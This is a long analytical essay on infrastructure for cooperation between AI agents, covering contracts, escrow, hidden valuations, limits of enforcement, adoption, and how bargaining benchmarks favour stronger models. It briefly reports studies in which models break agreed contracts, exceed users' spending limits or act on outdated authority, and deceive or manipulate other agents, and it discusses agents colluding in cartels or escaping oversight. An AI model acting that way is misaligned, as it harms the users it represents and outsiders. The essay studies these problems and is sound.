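Enforcement in CoopEval is free and never fails, which makes contracts look better than they would be in practice. A fee equal to a tenth of the gain from full cooperation would lower the average for contracts from 0.801 to 0.701, about the same as the average for mediation without a fee.

Unreliable enforcement could do more damage. As with bonds, the penalty has to rise as the chance of collecting it falls, so agents that write contracts assuming perfect enforcement may set penalties too low for a real system.

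Without enforcement, signing a contract may do little to make a model keep it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks of payments and deliveries. Even when the partner cooperated and the contract was easy to keep, the models broke it in 16% to 90% of runs. The rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the prompt told the models not to defect or described institutional incentives to comply, but they also earned significantly less.

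CoopEval also shows every player the full table of payoffs, so an agent can calculate exactly how large a payment has to be. The catering agents had private information and faced changing prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. In one of the most unpredictable settings, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on a contract that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better than the models. Showing the payoffs therefore makes CoopEval's results for contracts too high. It may also favour contracts over repetition, because an agent has to know what the other side gains by cheating to set the right penalty, but can return a favour without knowing what it cost the other side.

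Telling agents to maximise their own points lowers the starting score, which makes the gain from infrastructure look larger. Many users would probably not give this instruction, and an agent without it may be more honest from the start. If the average without a mechanism were 0.5, contracts that reached the same 0.801 would add about 0.3, less than half of what CoopEval measured. Testing with the instruction does, however, show that the contracts don't depend on goodwill.

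Good contract terms are easy to find in CoopEval's small games, because players have at most four actions and a contract can list every possible breach. Even so, most models found a contract that secured cooperation in the trust game only 50% to 67% of the time. Agents doing real work have many more ways to cheat, and a contract that covers only some of them will achieve less.

The games also leave out much of what already keeps people honest. Their baseline is a single deal between strangers with no law, no brand to protect and no customer service. A company that sells translations through a platform with refunds and reviews starts above 0.072, so it should expect to gain less than the 0.729 that contracts added in CoopEval.

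## What infrastructure cannot achieve even when it works

In CoopEval, enforcement never failed and every agent knew what each outcome was worth to the others. Better engineering can make real enforcement more reliable, but an agent still won't know how much its counterpart would be willing to pay, and that alone can prevent deals that would benefit both.

### Hidden valuations

Suppose one agent is negotiating to buy a translation of a short report from another. The translation would cost the seller between $0 and $120, and its value to the buyer falls in the same range. Every amount in that range is equally likely, the cost and the value are independent, and each agent knows only its own figure. The agents should trade whenever the translation is worth more to the buyer than it would cost the seller.

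A perfectly reliable escrow service could run the sale by having each agent secretly name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade. Each agent has a reason to exaggerate, because a more extreme price improves the terms of any deal that still goes through. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $30, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus $10. If the translation costs $60 and is worth $84, the seller asks for $70 and the buyer offers $66, so they don't make a trade that would have created $24 of value.

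Agents that play this way trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $30. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other rules would produce larger average gains in this case. They also proved that no arrangement can achieve every worthwhile trade if either agent may stay out when it expects to lose and no outsider adds money. This limit holds however the agents bargain, provided that each plays its best strategy, the ranges of possible costs and values overlap, and any amount within each range could occur.

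To calculate the loss, rescale both amounts to run from 0 to 1 and call the gap between value and cost *g*. A positive gap of size *g* has a probability density of 1 − *g*. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain per pair of agents would be

∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6.

If agents trade only when *g* is at least 1/4, the integral starts at 1/4 and equals 9/64, about 84% of 1/6. The agents miss the 44% of worthwhile trades that have the smallest gains.

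A subsidy could remove the loss. Suppose the escrow service charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither agent's report affects its own price, so neither has a reason to lie. But the service then loses an amount equal to the whole gain from each trade, an average of $20 per pair. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would work in this case.

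The loss is larger if the broker is a company that controls the market and maximizes its profit. It then arranges a trade only when the gap is at least 1/2, or $60 in the example. The average gain falls to 1/12, half of what is possible, and the broker takes half of that. The traders get a quarter of the possible gain, even though the broker keeps every promise it makes.

Other patterns of costs and values can be worse than the uniform one. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best arrangement always achieves at least half of the possible gains, and that in some cases it achieves no more than half. They also note that the best arrangement is often complex and depends on knowing exactly how likely each cost and value is. The operator of a new market for agents would rarely know this.

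Traders can avoid the limit in some markets. If the seller's cost can only be $10 or $40 and the buyer's value can only be $0 or $30, a fixed price of $20 achieves every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that two parties can also trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough or their wealth affects their choices enough. Earlier work it cites shows that the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Hidden valuations should therefore matter less for standard translations, which many agents buy and sell, than for an unusual job with one possible buyer and one possible seller.

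### Proving private facts

Agents might avoid the problem by proving their costs and values to each other, but this can weaken their bargaining position. A seller that proves its cost is only $60 may be offered only $61. Refusing to prove anything can also lower the price a seller gets. Sellers with high costs have a reason to prove them to justify a high price, so a buyer may take silence as a sign of low costs. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases in which one party would use the other's information to take all the gains. It finds that being able to prove facts can leave a party worse off in some equilibria.

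A proof can also reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong. But the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, which the other country could then attack. So the strong country refuses the inspection, the other country offers too little territory, and they fight.

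The conditional disclosure device from the section on binding promises would let the strong country admit inspectors only if the other side had committed not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices make possible even the outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out when nobody can verify private information. In 2023 they considered such devices out of reach for existing systems. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that agents may have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Some private facts may also be impossible to prove. A seller can show its bills, but no document establishes the most a user would pay for a translation.

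Proof works better when the secret is what's being sold. An inventor who explains an idea to an investor risks having it stolen, but an investor won't pay for an idea they haven't seen. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that both sides run their agents inside secure hardware, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. The system releases the idea and the payment together if they agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

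Suppose an invention is worth $100,000 with the investor's help and $40,000 without it. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the inventor reveals nothing without the hardware and keeps $40,000. With the hardware, the inventor gets $70,000 and the investor gets $30,000. But the model assumes the agents know what the deal is worth to both sides once the idea has been revealed. If the investor's valuation stayed private, the agents could still miss a good deal.

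### Conduct that nobody can check

A contract can depend only on what its enforcer can observe. A seller's agent might promise to delete a confidential manual after translating it, or to keep its contents from the buyer's competitors. If the agent breaks either promise, the buyer may never find out, or may discover the leak but be unable to show who was responsible. A guilty seller is then hardly more likely to lose its bond than an innocent one, so by the earlier bond formula, no bond the seller could afford would deter it from breaking the promise.

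Secure hardware can enforce the manual's deletion only while no one can take a copy out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation can't recall data it has sent to another or control what the recipient's agent does with it. In one precaution they describe, the sending agent works with placeholders, such as "customer ID", and separate software fills in only the details that the recipient may see. This could hide customers' names in a manual, but the translator still has to read the technical content.

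Enforcing the visible part of a job can make the rest worse. Suppose an evaluator can check the spelling and delivery time of translated instructions but can't tell whether an engineer would understand them. A seller's agent that maximises its pay will concentrate on spelling and speed, and larger bonuses for these would give it more reason to neglect clarity. A flat fee might produce a better translation if the seller takes pride in its work, but it would also give a lazy seller less reason to do anything well.

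### Losses larger than anyone can pay

Even when it is clear who caused a loss, that party may not have enough money to cover it. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". Someone who can't pay in full for the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose a translation company's agent translates the safety manuals for a factory. A mistake in a warning could cause an accident with losses of $2 million. A specialist check costs $1,000 and reduces the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.1%. The check prevents an average loss of $18,000, so it is worthwhile. But if the translation company has only $50,000, it can lose no more than that. The check then saves the company an average of only $450, so it skips the check, even if it is certain that a court would hold it responsible. It would need to have about $111,000 at stake before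 the check paid for itself.

A contract could require the company to hold $2 million of insurance. If the insurer can confirm that a specialist checked the translation, it can charge $18,000 less to insure it, which gives the company a good reason to pay for the check. If the insurer can't tell, it has to charge the same either way, and the company again saves nothing by being careful. Shavell also found that parties with few assets have too little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because they would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

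Secure hardware has a similar limit. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the hardware provider weighs the value of stealing a secret against the penalty for being caught. With one provider, a 90% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, secrets worth up to $9 million are safe. If the provider could pay only $100,000, the limit would fall to $900,000. Splitting a secret among several providers can raise the limit, because they would have to conspire to steal it.

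Compensation is a poor remedy for a death or a leak of medical records, whoever pays it. Reid and colleagues recommend human review of an agent's most consequential actions and hard limits on its speed and resource use. These controls don't depend on the owner's wealth, but they slow the agent down and apply only to agents whose owners or operators adopt them.

### Agents that don't take part

If 60% of agents join a contract system at random, both agents belong to it in only 36% of possible pairs (0.6 × 0.6). For three-party deals, the figure falls to about 22%. Rival standards reduce coverage further. The table compares one standard with two equally popular standards that don't work together.

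| Agents that join either standard | Pairs covered by one standard | Pairs covered by two rival standards |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 90% | 81% | 40.5% |

Coverage can be better than this if agents that often trade with one another join together. But it can protect people less than the figures suggest, because agents that plan to cheat have the strongest reason to stay out.

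Agents have less reason to join a system when few others have joined. In the first section's translation deal, an agent gains 1 when both sides are honest instead of both cheating. Suppose membership costs 0.3 per deal and makes honesty possible only with other members. Joining is then worthwhile only if more than 30% of an agent's partners have joined. Below that level members leave, and above it more agents join. Companies that build a system to solve a social dilemma may therefore first face a stag hunt, in which everyone would join if they expected enough others to join.

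Chan and colleagues note that communication protocols and agent IDs rely heavily on wide adoption, but a company can use oversight layers and rollbacks to correct its own agents even if nobody else uses them. Developers with few resources might therefore start with oversight layers and rollbacks, although these do less for cooperation between agents with no prior dealings.

Standards bodies can help agents join the same system, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology took up agent identity and standards in 2026. A common standard would make it easier to join and help prevent the split described in the table's last column. However, Reid and colleagues warn that Microsoft, Amazon and Google could adopt different standards or implement the same one differently. No institution is clearly responsible for making their identity systems work together.

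Some markets have an operator that can make everyone follow the same rules. For example, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the seller and the banks recognise that an agent is buying on a cardholder's behalf. Nobody has the authority to make every agent on the open internet identify itself, so Reid and colleagues describe coverage there as "incomplete by construction".

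Governments could instead regulate the services that agents need for particularly risky activities. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents might need identification to open a bank account, rent AI chips or synthesise biological material. If every bank refused accounts to unidentified agents, the rule would work without most other agents having to join any scheme.

Strict rules can also drive agents elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary payment systems might turn to cryptocurrency, where transactions are harder to reverse and less supervised. Some agents might even have no human owner and run on poorly monitored computers, leaving their victims with nobody to sue. Before tightening a rule, a government therefore has to consider both how many agents would move out of its reach and how much safer the rest would become.

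### Agents that misread their users or the rules

A binding contract can hold a user to a deal they didn't want. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it while the agent is still negotiating. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller may already have shipped the goods or hired subcontractors, so the company has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

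The two agents can also understand the same words differently. To a seller, "delivery" might mean sending the translated file, while the buyer might expect someone to install the text on its website. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents state their understanding of the terms before committing, and that users have a cooling-off period in which to cancel. This period protects users from their agents' mistakes, but it also weakens the commitment, because a buyer could use it to abandon a fair deal after finding a slightly cheaper seller.

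Agents may also respond badly to protections that should make cooperation safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to act for an inventor negotiating with an investor, under rules like those in Stephenson and colleagues' system. They varied what each model knew about its surroundings. Another model then scored how much of the invention each one had revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

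| What the model learned | Average amount revealed |
|---|---|
| It was not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| It was in secure hardware, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It was in secure hardware, and the proof passed | 0.468 |
| It was in secure hardware, but the proof failed | 0.091 |

Every model revealed less after a failed proof than after an unsupported claim of security. A successful proof had much less consistent effects, with seven models revealing more and three revealing less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531.

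Some of this caution may be sensible. None of the models was in secure hardware, and the "proof" was a simulated result that an attacker could imitate. It is harder to explain why proof of security made three models more secretive. In a separate test with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park expected confidential negotiations to help players form alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. Making cooperation safe was not enough to get these players to cooperate, just as it was not enough for the agents in earlier experiments that failed to use a helpful mediator.

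### Whether agents need training as well

Changing the agent is a natural response to these failures. Bottazzi and Park suggest several remedies, including fine-tuning models to judge evidence of security better. A developer could also train an agent to recheck its spending limit before it signs.

Training might also help where nobody can enforce a promise. An agent strongly disposed to keep its word would delete the confidential manual even if the buyer could never check. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a person has approved them. They consider this a better starting point than mandatory identity checks throughout the economy, which would be burdensome and hard to apply consistently.

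A buyer still can't choose how the seller trains its agent, so the first section's objection to relying on training still applies. Reid and colleagues advise owners of agents in open systems to assume that any other agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. Training an agent to cooperate can also make it easier to exploit. They cite a test based on the party game Werewolf in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, whereas with competent human players each side would win about half. In other research they cite, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a group debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

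This objection is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but training is still useful. A user benefits from an agent that understands instructions and recognises a safe contract, no matter how other people train theirs. A few large developers could also influence many agents at once by changing the models they supply. But the coverage problem applies to training too. If 90% of agents had reliable training, both sides would have it in only 81% of randomly chosen pairs, and a fraudster could deliberately choose an agent without it.

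Better information about models would help users decide whom to trust. Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards", regular reports by developers on how their models behave in use, including how often they cheat on tasks. A buyer could consult one before sending a confidential manual to a seller's agent. But the card would describe the model in general, and the seller could have prompted or retrained its agent to keep a copy of the manual.

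## Whether infrastructure favours the more capable agents

Suppose two agents could make a trade that creates $100 of value, but neither will risk sending its goods first, so both get nothing. An escrow service makes the trade safe. If the agents bargain equally well, each gains $50. If one bargains better, it might take $70 and leave the other $30. Both are better off than without escrow, but the gap between their gains has grown from $0 to $40.

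Step 3 still holds for the models, but escrow raised both agents' system capability, one by more than twice as much as the other.

How much this matters depends on what the users do next. If they never compete, the one with the weaker agent has $30 more than before. If they later bid for the same house, that user is at a disadvantage because the other gained $40. The user who gained $40 can also spend it on a still better agent and start the next deal with a larger advantage.

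### Replacing a skill and rewarding one

Infrastructure narrows the gap between weak and strong agents when it does a job that weak agents do badly. Suppose 20% of sellers are frauds, and a buyer gains $20 from an honest seller but loses $100 to a fraud. A weak agent that can't tell them apart would expect to lose $4 per offer (0.8 × $20 − 0.2 × $100), so it stays out of the market. A strong agent that spots 90% of the frauds expects to gain $14 per offer.

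A registry then starts warning every buyer about 95% of the frauds. The weak agent now expects $15 per offer. The strong agent can still spot 90% of the frauds that the registry misses, so it expects $15.90. The gap has shrunk from $14 to 90 cents because the registry leaves few frauds for the strong agent's vetting to catch.

Contracts can favour more capable agents if agents have to draft and negotiate them. A strong agent can foresee more ways to cheat, notice a harmful clause and argue for terms that suit its user. Some services help weak agents but still leave room for strong ones to gain an advantage. Escrow, for example, spares a weak agent from judging whether a stranger will pay, but the agent still has to negotiate the price.

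### How each model did in CoopEval

CoopEval's six models differed widely, which its averages don't show. The table shows what each model earned across all match-ups, on the same scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation). The reputation column covers the version in which agents saw only their partner's own history.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
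|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.133 | 0.650 | 0.200 | 0.853 | 1.138 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.085 | 0.627 | 0.284 | 0.868 | 1.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.143 | 0.588 | 0.325 | 0.760 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.090 | 0.535 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.778 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.111 | 0.624 | 0.375 | 0.863 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o | −0.132 | 0.496 | 0.344 | 0.243 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o's distance from the best model | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

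GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, started below 0 because it sometimes cooperated with models that defected. Mediation and contracts both raised its earnings, but they raised the best model's by more. GPT-4o gained less partly because it often failed to use the mediator. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it recognised the best choice in its written reasoning, then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

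Repetition roughly halved the gap between GPT-4o and the best model, and reputation nearly eliminated it. But even the best model scored only 0.399 under reputation, so the agents were more equal mainly because they all did badly.

Results under contracts don't simply follow capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below Qwen3-30B, a much cheaper model, and gained less from contracts than GPT-4o did. The margins of error for Claude and Qwen are wide (±0.289 and ±0.269), so their order could be due to chance. Still, poor drafting is unlikely to explain Claude's low score, because 83% of the contracts it proposed in the trust game secured cooperation, the highest share of any model. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, so an agent that is good at securing cooperation can evidently still be bad at keeping a share of the proceeds.

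Both versions of Gemini scored above 1 under contracts, more than they would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Full cooperation produces the largest possible total in all four games, so the excess must have come from other players.

A weaker agent's success can also depend on which other agents are present. With contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B earned the second most when all six models were equally common, but the second least after simulated selection had replaced the less successful models.

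Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, in which players only need to coordinate. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve it for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers suggest that contracts could be too complicated for weaker models, especially in games harder than these.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

CoopEval's games have few actions and known payoffs, which leaves little to bargain over. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests bargaining more directly. Nine models bought and sold 50 real products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had a budget, the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and they could negotiate for up to 30 rounds.

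Zhu and colleagues measured what a weak agent costs its user by comparing prices in 39 cases where every pairing they examined reached a deal. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, neither had an advantage. Replacing the seller's agent with one of three weaker models lowered the average price by 7% to 14%, while replacing the buyer's agent raised it by 1% to 2%. A seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price does, because the seller's costs stay the same.

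These models are old, and no real money changed hands. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with newer models and real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a $100 budget and told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers and bargained in a shared chat channel without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and participants exchanged goods according to the results of only one. In that version, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

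In two other versions, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. Across all four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

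The employees barely noticed the difference, giving Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits if people think the stronger one is worth paying for, and the participants were volunteers from a single office. But if users can't tell that their agent is getting them poor deals, competition won't push them towards a better one.

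*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested unequal agents in business purchasing. A buyer that privately knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller over the quantity and the total payment. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations.

Weaker models were much more likely to accept contracts that lost money for one side. The cheapest class of model did so in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the most capable. The most capable models also achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gains, compared with 91.0% for the cheapest.

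These three studies compare agents in markets that already work. They show how large the gap between more and less capable agents can be once trade is possible, but not how large it was before, so they can't establish how much of the gap the infrastructure caused.

### Stronger models are not always better bargainers

Zhu and colleagues found that, across six sizes of Qwen2.5, larger versions got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. The pattern is much weaker between different model families.

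*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested models as buyers in nine kinds of market, including monopolies and markets with dishonest sellers. The score combined the price with how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. GPT-4o scored 1.247 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 1.240. GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator in Zhu and colleagues' study, did about as well as either. By contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.381 and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 1.044.

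Results from two language models bargaining with each other are hard to interpret, because a good deal may reflect one agent's skill or the other's mistakes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by testing 13 models against the same simulated opponent, whose offers followed a fixed set of rules. Each model negotiated 1,800 times. When a deal was possible, all but one model reached it at least 95% of the time. The share of the available gains that they captured varied far more:

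| Negotiator | Share of available gains |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% |
| Simple rule that concedes 30% each round | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% |

Among the top models, a newer or more expensive one doesn't reliably get a better deal. Gemma-4-31B, whose weights are freely available, did better than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its successor. An old, small model at the bottom of the ranking did worse than a program only a few lines long.

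Liang and Xu found that a model's developer predicted its share of the gains better than its capability did. When two copies of the same model bargained, buyers took an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's most capable model kept 27% when it sold to the leading models from the other two companies. Within one family, however, the stronger model usually did better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, for example, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9% of the gains and a GPT-5-mini buyer took 35.2%.

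How fast an agent responds can matter more than how capable it is or who developed it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality. A restaurant with a fast agent could therefore beat a better restaurant, however capable the customer's agent was.

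### When commitment devices become useful

Chan and colleagues say that commitment devices are most useful when agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. They add that developers could delay infrastructure for capabilities that are further off. If they are right, the users who benefit most from contracts at first will be those who already have strong agents.

This advantage could be temporary. Any agent above a certain level of skill may be able to use a contract system well, and cheap models may soon reach that level. CoopEval gives some support for this, since under contracts Gemini 3 Flash did about as well without reasoning as with it.

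But the capability an agent needs probably rises with the difficulty of the deal. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with real products and price histories from Amazon, where the range of possible prices was much wider and the room for agreement much narrower. The stronger models tended to do better than before and the weaker ones worse. An agent that is adequate now may therefore be too weak once agents take on more complicated contracts.

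Waiting for cheap models to improve also has a drawback, because protections for weak agents are probably easier to add before a system is widely adopted.

### The incentive to build stronger agents

A critic could argue that infrastructure speeds up capability progress by making stronger agents more profitable. In the opening example, better bargaining earns nothing without escrow, because no trade takes place, but with escrow it raises the better bargainer's share from an equal $50 to $70.

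If both users can buy this advantage, they face a new social dilemma. Suppose an upgrade costs $15 per deal, and that agents of equal skill split the $100 evenly. The first user's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Second user keeps its agent | Second user upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| First user keeps its agent | $50, $50 | $30, $55 |
| First user upgrades | $55, $30 | $35, $35 |

Each user gains $5 by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade and end with $35 each, instead of the $50 each they could have had with their old agents. They are still better off than without escrow, but the developer has taken $30 of the $100.

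Infrastructure that replaces a skill has the opposite effect. Before the registry of frauds existed, a buyer would have paid up to $14 per offer for an agent that could vet sellers, but only up to 90 cents afterwards. The overall effect on investment depends on which skills the infrastructure replaces and which it makes more valuable. None of the studies above measures that overall effect.

The effect may not be large, for several reasons. Developers also improve their models for programming, research and many other uses, so trade between agents may account for only a small part of their revenue. Paying for a more capable model doesn't always lead to better deals, as the results for GPT-5.5 and Gemma-4-31B suggest. Competition can limit what a skilled bargainer gains, because a buyer who is offered $30 of the value by one seller can look for another who offers $40.

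Users may also be able to improve their share without a better model. Liang and Xu's prompts told both agents how much each side would lose from delay. These figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the gains. A user can therefore improve an agent's position by telling it to act as if it can wait, although the best level of patience depends on the model and its role. But in Anthropic's trial, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the prices they got.

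### Training as the alternative

Defenders of infrastructure can reply that it should be compared with training cooperative skills into models. Training can also widen the gaps between agents, and the skills it produces may help agents take value as well as create it.

Oh and colleagues, for example, used their score as feedback to improve models' bargaining, through both prompts and fine-tuning. The score has three parts: how far the price is below the most the buyer would pay, how far the buyer moved the seller from its opening price, and how well the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. The first two increase when the buyer gains at the seller's expense. A company that trained its agent this way would have an advantage over sellers whose agents lacked similar training.

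An escrow service or registry can serve both sides of a deal on the same terms. Its operator can also add protections for less capable agents, which a seller can't do by changing its own model.

This reply works better against training in bargaining than against training in honesty, because an agent trained to keep its promises takes nothing from its partner. Training can also spread widely if a developer publishes the model, while an escrow service with high fees may exclude the users who most need it. The comparison therefore depends on what developers train agents to do and who can afford those agents. If both approaches widen the gap between more and less capable agents, infrastructure has the advantage that its designers can limit how much bargaining skill matters.

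### Designs that protect weaker agents

The most direct protection is to leave less to bargain over. In the earlier translation example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value could each be anything from $0 to $120. If the market sets a price of $60, each agent only has to accept or refuse. They trade when the cost is below $60 and the value is above it. This happens in a quarter of pairs, and each trade creates $60 on average. The expected gain is therefore $15 per pair, or 75% of the $20 possible if every worthwhile trade took place.

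The best bargaining arrangement achieves 84%, or about $16.88. A standard price therefore gives up less than $2 per pair, and it makes bargaining skill worthless. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the 84% assumes that both agents bargain perfectly.

However, whoever sets the price then has the power that skilled bargainers had. At $60, buyers and sellers each gain an average of $7.50 per pair. At $80, sellers' average gain rises to $8.89 and buyers' falls to $4.44. A platform that depends on sellers might prefer $80. Standard prices also suit routine jobs better than unusual ones, whose costs and values are hard to predict.

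Default contracts can do the same for other terms. In the translation deal from the first section, a platform could supply a contract with a penalty of 1.5 for cheating, so neither agent would have to work out the amount. Default contracts would have helped less with GPT-4o, which failed to use good mediators that others had proposed. A platform could address this by applying the default unless an agent opts out, provided users know about it.

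Restricting negotiation to numbers is a less reliable way to help weak agents. When Liang and Xu stopped agents from using ordinary language, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3% in deals between two copies of GPT-5-mini. But the same rule shifted gains towards sellers for two of Google's models. A rule that looks neutral can therefore favour different users depending on which models they have.

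Spending limits protect against the worst mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, although both were told not to. Even o3, the best negotiator overall, did so in 2.7%. Payment software that blocks any payment above the limit would stop these purchases, whatever the agent had agreed to.

A spending limit works best if it is tight and the seller doesn't know what it is. Some buyers' agents told sellers their budgets when asked, then accepted prices above normal retail. Agents with generous budgets also didn't bargain as hard, and average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. A user who gives an agent access to a full bank account may therefore pay more for the same product, even if the agent never exceeds its authority.

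Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weak models. Before an agent signs, ordinary software would calculate whether the deal loses money and block it if so. This could prevent many of the loss-making contracts that the cheapest models accepted, as long as the user supplies accurate costs. It wouldn't stop a strong opponent from taking nearly all the profit.

A platform could offer a simple bargaining program to anyone with a weak agent. A program that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit in each round captured twice as large a share as GPT-4o-mini. But a strong opponent that knew the rule could wait, since the program would move 83% of the way to its limit within five rounds. The platform would have to keep the rule secret or vary it, whereas a standard price works even if everyone knows it.

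Better search and a change in timing would help with the problems that Bansal and colleagues found. The best models they tested came close to the largest possible gains for customers and businesses only under ideal search conditions, and did much worse as the market grew. A good shared search service would reduce each agent's need to find the right businesses itself. The market could also reduce the advantage of speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and then delivering them together in random order. Businesses would have less reason to pay for the fastest agent, though customers would wait a little longer for an answer.

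## Cooperation that harms people outside the agreement

Standard prices and spending limits protect the people whose agents take part in a deal, but not people outside it, who also have no chance to refuse its terms. Whether the added cooperation is good on balance (step 4) therefore depends on how often and how badly agents' agreements harm outsiders.

### Exclusion, coercion and competition

Dafoe and colleagues see three possible downsides to progress on cooperation. One is that a group can cooperate to take from everyone else. Companies that fix prices, students who share exam answers and reviewers who ask authors for money all cooperate successfully. Societies forbid this because other people benefit when companies compete and students work alone. A group can also harm others without taking from them, as when a country becomes more united and therefore more dangerous to its rivals.

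Another downside is that improving cooperation may make coercion more effective, because many cooperative skills are dual-use, as Clifton and Martin also argued. Even research on institutions can help someone manipulate them for a small group's benefit.

Cooperation also often depends on coercion or competition, so it is hard to promote cooperation without promoting them too. A contract works because each party accepts a punishment for breaking it. Competition between groups seems to have driven much of the growth of cooperation in evolution and human history. Developers might therefore teach agents to cooperate by making teams of them compete, which would also teach them to fight.

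If a contract system enforces whatever agents sign, they can join cartels or make threats with the skills they already have, even though escrow and contracts don't make them better at deceiving or fighting.

### Illegal markets without courts

Illegal online markets show that escrow and ratings can also support harmful trade. People who buy and sell drugs can't sue each other and usually don't know each other's names. Yet Silk Road, the first large site of this kind, had annual revenue of more than $100 million at its height in 2013, according to an estimate cited in *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021). *Dark net drug markets* argues that such sites are more efficient than conventional drug markets because their rules and central management solve coordination problems.

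Escrow on these sites works much as it does in the proposals for AI agents. Agora, one of Silk Road's successors, held the buyer's payment until the buyer reported that the goods had arrived (*Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, 2017). Some sellers refused escrow and asked to be paid in advance.

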